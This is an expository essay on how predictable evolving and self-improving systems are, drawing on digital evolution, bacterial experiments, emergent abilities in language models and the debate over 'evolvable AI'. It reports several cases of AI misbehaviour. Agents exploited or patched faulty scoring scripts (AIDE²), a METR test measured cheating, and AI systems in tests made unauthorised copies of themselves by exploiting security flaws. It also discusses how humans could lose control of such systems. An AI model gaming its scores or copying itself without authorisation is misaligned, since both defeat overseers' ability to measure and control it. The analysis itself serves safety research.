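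*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do. Suppose one agent solves 45 per cent of its tasks and its descendants average 42, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 50. Selecting by the agents' own scores would favour the first, but selecting by their descendants' scores would favour the second. The drawback is that creating and testing the descendants takes compute, and the rating isn't meaningful until that is done.

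A system's progress need not speed up even if it gets better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues start from a long-standing pattern in research, in which each advance takes more work than the one before. If every new version works 10 per cent faster but the next improvement takes 20 per cent more work, each step takes 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if the system's ability to make improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Measuring this requires repeated, resource-intensive runs, which the ignition test lacked the resources for.

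## How far can the outcome of such a process be predicted?

One can try to predict how fast an evolving or self-improving system will improve, what kind of behaviour it will produce, the exact mechanism behind that behaviour, or when a particular ability will appear. Some of these are much easier to predict than others. Anyone repeating the Avida experiment with all nine rewards, for example, could expect EQU to evolve in about half of the runs, but could not say in advance which program would perform it or how many steps it would take. Similarly, in the Core War experiment by Kumar and colleagues, winners from separate runs became more alike in behaviour but not in code.

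### Replaying evolution

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if the history of life were rerun from some early point. He expected very different organisms and thought the experiment was impossible. Researchers have since done it on a small scale with bacteria and programs. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) explains why the result is hard to predict. Selection may lead to the same few good solutions every time, but the outcome may also depend on the order in which mutations happen to appear.

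Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, describe a design that Michael Travisano's team introduced. The team grew twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* on glucose for 2,000 generations, took three samples from each, and grew all 36 on maltose for another 1,000. The design separates three contributions to the final result:

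- Adaptation is the change in the overall average.
- Chance is the variation among populations with the same ancestor.
- History is the variation among groups with different ancestors.

Suppose two ancestors have fitness 1 and 3. The first has three descendant populations that end at 7, 8 and 9, and the second has three that end at 9, 10 and 11. Average fitness rises from 2 to 9, and this increase of 7 is due to adaptation. Chance accounts for the spread of one unit either side of each group's average, and history accounts for the gap of 2 between the two averages.

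On maltose, selection largely erased the differences in fitness that had built up on glucose. *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) found that the size of this effect depends on how much the environment changes. Populations of Digitalia, a type of digital organism, adapted faster when the new environment was very different from the old one than when the two were similar, and their history mattered less.

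Bundy and colleagues also varied how long populations evolved before entering a new environment. They started ten Avida populations from the same program and rewarded 38 logic functions for 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), or about 66,000 generations. They took the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. Each of these 30 programs founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. One environment rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

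In the environment that kept the old rewards, adaptation contributed several times as much to fitness as history when the history was shortest, but no more than history when it was longest. In the environment with only new rewards, adaptation contributed more than history within a few thousand updates, even when the history was longest. For each of the ten original populations, a long history reduced later gains more when the old rewards remained than when all the rewards were new. If the environment made no difference, the probability of all ten differing in the same direction would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

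Bundy and colleagues describe this as history constraining adaptation. The effect probably arises partly because populations with a long history could already perform more of the old functions and so had less left to gain. Either way, a population's past performance helps predict the outcome when the new task resembles the old one, but the rewards in the new environment matter more when it does not.

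Genome length was under little selection, and adaptation contributed almost nothing to it in either environment. Nearly all of the variation came from chance and history. Knowing the rewards therefore helps to predict the traits they favour but is little help in predicting the rest of the program.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Lenski's own experiment with *E. coli* has run since 1988. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how the laboratory transfers 1 per cent of each of twelve populations to fresh medium every day and stores samples every 500 generations. Researchers measure fitness by growing an evolved population together with the ancestor and comparing how fast the two multiply.

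Fitness rose in steps during the first 2,000 generations and then more slowly, as if it were approaching a limit. But in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), Lenski reports that a curve without a limit fits the data better than an equally simple curve with one. Its form is:

w(t) = (1 + bt)^a

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, close to the fitted values, fitness is 1.27 after 2,000 generations, 1.48 after 10,000 and 1.74 after 50,000.

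Fitness follows a curve of this kind if improvements become harder to make as fitness rises. Suppose the rate of improvement is c/w^m, where c and m are constants. Starting from w = 1, the solution is w = (1 + (m + 1)ct)^(1/(m + 1)), which has the same form, with a equal to 1/(m + 1). Progress never stops, but it slows greatly. If a is 0.1, then m is 9, and at a fitness of 1.5 the population improves only about 1/38 as fast as it did at the start.

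Lenski reports that the curve, when fitted to only the early part of the record, also accurately predicted fitness far into the future. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) extended the test by 10,000 generations with more than 1,100 new measurements, and the curve without a limit again fitted better. The twelve populations differed only slightly in fitness.

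The rate was predictable in the bacteria probably because it summed the effects of many mutations, none of which dominated the total for long. If progress consists of 100 independent gains, each varying by as much as its own average, the total varies by about 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there are only four such gains. In Avida, a single new function can greatly increase a program's speed, which may be why the ten populations in Bundy's experiment reached very different levels of fitness despite starting from the same program.

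The timing of a particular new ability was much harder to predict. The bacteria's medium contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it after 15 years, with no sign beforehand in the smooth fitness curve. After 30 years, it was still the only population that had done so.

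The long wait alone cannot show whether this population had a special history or was just lucky. One success in 12 populations over 15 years is a rate of one per 180 population-years. At that rate, the other eleven populations would produce 0.9 successes on average in the next 15 years, with a 40 per cent chance of none. Zachary Blount and colleagues therefore restarted the successful population from frozen samples of different ages. Citrate use evolved again more often from the later samples, so earlier mutations had made it more likely. Leon and colleagues argue that the population also had to keep this potential until competition from other beneficial mutations subsided.

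Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde's group evolved the same ability to use citrate much faster by selecting for it directly. They isolated 46 independent mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) points out that the lack of further successes in Lenski's flasks gives the impression of a highly contingent path. Both results can be right because the experiments had different set-ups. An estimate of how long an ability takes to evolve may not apply when that ability is rewarded more strongly.

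### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They gave many examples in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. The smaller GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition, but the one with 13 billion parameters could do some. Wei and colleagues concluded that researchers could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

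Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right independently with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
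| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an answer counts only if every digit is correct, raising the accuracy per digit from 50 to 80 per cent looks like slow progress, and raising it further to 95 looks like a breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks occurred under two metrics, one of which required an exact match. When they scored arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing suitable metrics.

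This was a good reply to the claim that the jumps were unpredictable in principle, but people often need the exact answer. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the useful ability can appear quickly even when the underlying skill improves slowly. EQU appeared in much the same way. Someone tracking only EQU would have seen nothing until the last mutation produced it, but they could have seen the lineage getting closer if they had also tracked the instructions EQU needed.

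Later work has made forecasts of this kind look possible but unreliable. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reviewed published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks and found that performance improved predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) identified another source of sudden jumps. They trained models of the same size repeatedly, changing only the random numbers, and found that on some tasks some models learned the skill and the rest did not. The share that learned it rose gradually with size, but seeing this takes many runs. A developer who trains one model of each size sees only a jump.

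A forecast also needs a reliable starting measurement. In METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon varied by a factor of at least 24 depending on how METR counted cheating. Even if time horizons doubled steadily every six months, forecasts based on the lowest and highest estimates would give dates more than two years apart for the same ability.

### From evolving programs to self-improving AI

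People often cite the surprises of digital evolution as a warning about AI. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The process keeps whatever scores well, whether or not it does what the designer wanted.
2. The score is an imperfect measure of what the designer wanted.
3. The system's software, hardware or surroundings have properties that the designer has not taken into account.
4. The search tries enough variants, or good enough ones, to find gains that depend on these errors and properties.

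If all four conditions hold, some improvements will probably exploit something the designer overlooked. In a self-improving system, such an improvement could also become part of the procedure that produces later improvements.

The premise about selection applies to most of the AI systems described so far. Reinforcement learning strengthens high-scoring behaviour, and AlphaEvolve and AIDE² keep high-scoring programs. Unlike random mutation, a language model generates variants in response to instructions, so the designer's intention affects which variants it proposes, though not which of them survive.

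Scores vary greatly in how well they measure the intended goal. Anyone can check exactly whether a method for multiplying matrices is correct, which leaves almost no room for an exploit. Ordinary software tests leave much more, as the GenProg results show. The argument therefore applies more strongly to an agent that must write useful software than to one searching for mathematical constructions that can be checked exactly.

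The overlooked properties in Thompson's and Layzell's circuits were physical, but for a coding agent they are more likely to be in the surrounding software. AIDE², for example, evolved an agent with a patch for a fault in its scoring script, although nobody had asked for one. A language-model system tries far fewer variants than a typical evolutionary run (99 rewrites in AIDE², compared with millions of programs in Avida), so it has fewer chances to find an exploit by luck. But the model can draw on a lot of information about how software and tests work, which makes each attempt more likely to find one.

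Selected anecdotes cannot show how often such problems occur, but some experiments have measured this. In the comparison by Pelleriti and colleagues, the public score rose while the private score fell in nine of 30 combinations of framework and problem. The first AIDE² agent exploited an isolated speed measurement in 55 per cent of cases. These rates apply only to the systems and tasks tested, but they show that the problem is not limited to a few anecdotes.

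Another objection is that random mutation changes a genome without regard to the consequences, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This difference affects what a developer can predict. In reinforcement learning, training can strengthen an exploit only if the model sometimes produces it. If a model uses an exploit in 0.1 per cent of its attempts and each round of training doubles the odds, it will use the exploit in about half of its attempts after ten rounds. A developer who samples thousands of attempts before training could find the exploit while it is still rare.

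Edits written by a model can also draw on lessons from earlier generations, which random mutation cannot pass on. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution in AI. The notes that agents leave for later generations in Hyperagents fit the Lamarckian type, in which offspring inherit characteristics acquired during life. Avida is therefore a weak basis for predicting how fast such a system will improve or what its code will look like. It is a stronger basis for predicting that the system will exploit faulty scores, because that depends on which changes the system keeps, regardless of their source.

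Most evolving systems stalled, which is evidence against predictions of unlimited improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most self-improvement loops in language-model systems also level off quickly. But a system can surprise people before it stalls, as Tierra did. Levelling off is also not inevitable, since Lenski's bacteria kept improving for 60,000 generations in a constant environment, though ever more slowly.

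### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AI systems evolvable if their components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Drawing on biology and decades of digital evolution, they argue that such systems may soon emerge from current trends and that people debating AI safety have paid too little attention to this possibility. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment.

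The breeder scenario already exists. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* (The Brighter Side of News) gives evolved prompts and AutoML-Zero as examples. Müller and colleagues think that people could lose control even in this scenario. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), their reasoning is that farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect people's control over the animals' reproduction, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode control.

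Whether selecting for capacity reduces controllability depends on how the two traits vary together. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.2, and offspring inherit both fully. If developers always choose parents one standard deviation above average in capacity, controllability falls by 0.2 each round, or by 2 after ten rounds, provided the variation stays the same. If the correlation is zero, controllability does not change, and if it is positive, controllability rises. Developers can also select for controllability directly, although this works only as well as their tests for it. The risk is real, but researchers would have to measure the correlation to estimate its size.

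The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is more distant. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* calls the breeder scenario domestication and the ecosystem scenario "going feral". He argues that most current examples are domesticated because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes the same case for a general audience. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, nevertheless agrees with the other side that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

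Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so rare catastrophic failures can escape their tests. For example, a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the 95 per cent confidence level, or about 300 failures in a million uses.

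Developers can predict failures somewhat better than by counting those seen in tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way with the number of prompts, so the team could predict harmful behaviour at up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method relies on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, which might not hold if a self-improving system changes the model or the way people use it.

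Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves on other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but say that such abilities allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

Copying leads to that transition only if the copies vary, pass on their variations, and leave an average of at least one surviving copy each. If the average is 0.9, a lineage that starts with one copy will average ten copies in total before it dies out. If it is 1.1, the lineage can keep growing until it runs out of resources. Self-copying tests would be more informative if they estimated this average under realistic conditions, with administrators looking for the copies and deleting them.

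Part of the reply concerns what people should do rather than what will happen. Müller and colleagues quote the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They then argue that the only acceptable course is to address the risks according to the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. This rule is stronger than the declaration's, which still requires measures to be cost-effective. They also compare the situation to the one before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how such a disease could emerge. If the comparison holds, it supports forecasting the kind of event but not its date.

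In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose assessing five properties so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable. The properties are listed below, with two systems for comparison.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Makes copies on its own | Yes | No, an outside program chooses the parents |
| Changes persist and are inherited | Yes, in memory | Yes, in the archive |
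| Source of variation | Copying errors and other random changes | Agents edit their own code |
| Source of selection | Competition for memory and processor time | Benchmark scores |
| Access to outside resources | None | Commands in a restricted environment |

Both systems contain a working evolutionary loop, yet neither could spread across the internet, so having such a loop would be a poor threshold for regulation. Rana and Singh's limits are better targeted because they include bans on systems acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Rana and Singh also want developers to record how prompts, memories and model versions descend from one another. Avida's ancestry records let researchers trace how EQU evolved, mutation by mutation, and similar records could help investigators find when an unwanted behaviour entered a lineage of agents.

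### What can be checked in advance

A random-search baseline shows which results are easy to reach without selection. It would have shown that replicators were not especially rare in BFF and that spinning was common among Watson and Ficici's robots. For a system based on a language model, the equivalent is to draw many independent attempts from the model before starting the search. The search can probably find any exploit that appears in those attempts.

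Repeated runs show how much an outcome depends on chance, but detecting a rare outcome takes many runs. One success in twelve runs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 38 per cent. If the true rate is one in twelve, it takes 35 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the outcome at least once. A SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost 22,000 dollars, so 35 runs would cost 770,000 dollars. Developers could repeat smaller versions instead, but some abilities may appear only in longer runs.

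Held-out tests can reveal improvements that apply only to the tests used for selection. However, a held-out test stops being independent once its results decide which candidates survive, as the private grade did in AIDE². Even an independent test may miss a problem if it resembles the selection tests too closely.

Inspecting the mechanism can reveal failures that tests miss. Knierim and colleagues found that their detector for self-replicators gave a high score to a program that was slowly destroying itself. Each copy shifted the program by two places, but most of its bytes formed a repeating pattern, so 56 of the 64 still matched. After enough copies, the part that did the copying would wrap round to the front and break. The detector ran each program only five times in a row, which was too few to show this, but the failure could be predicted from how the program copied itself.

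*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* traces how the step counter worked in Avida programs that evolved to count their steps, and which changes produced it. Such analysis is slow even for short programs. Srikanth and colleagues could not say which parts of their evolved research agent mattered, even though they could read its code.
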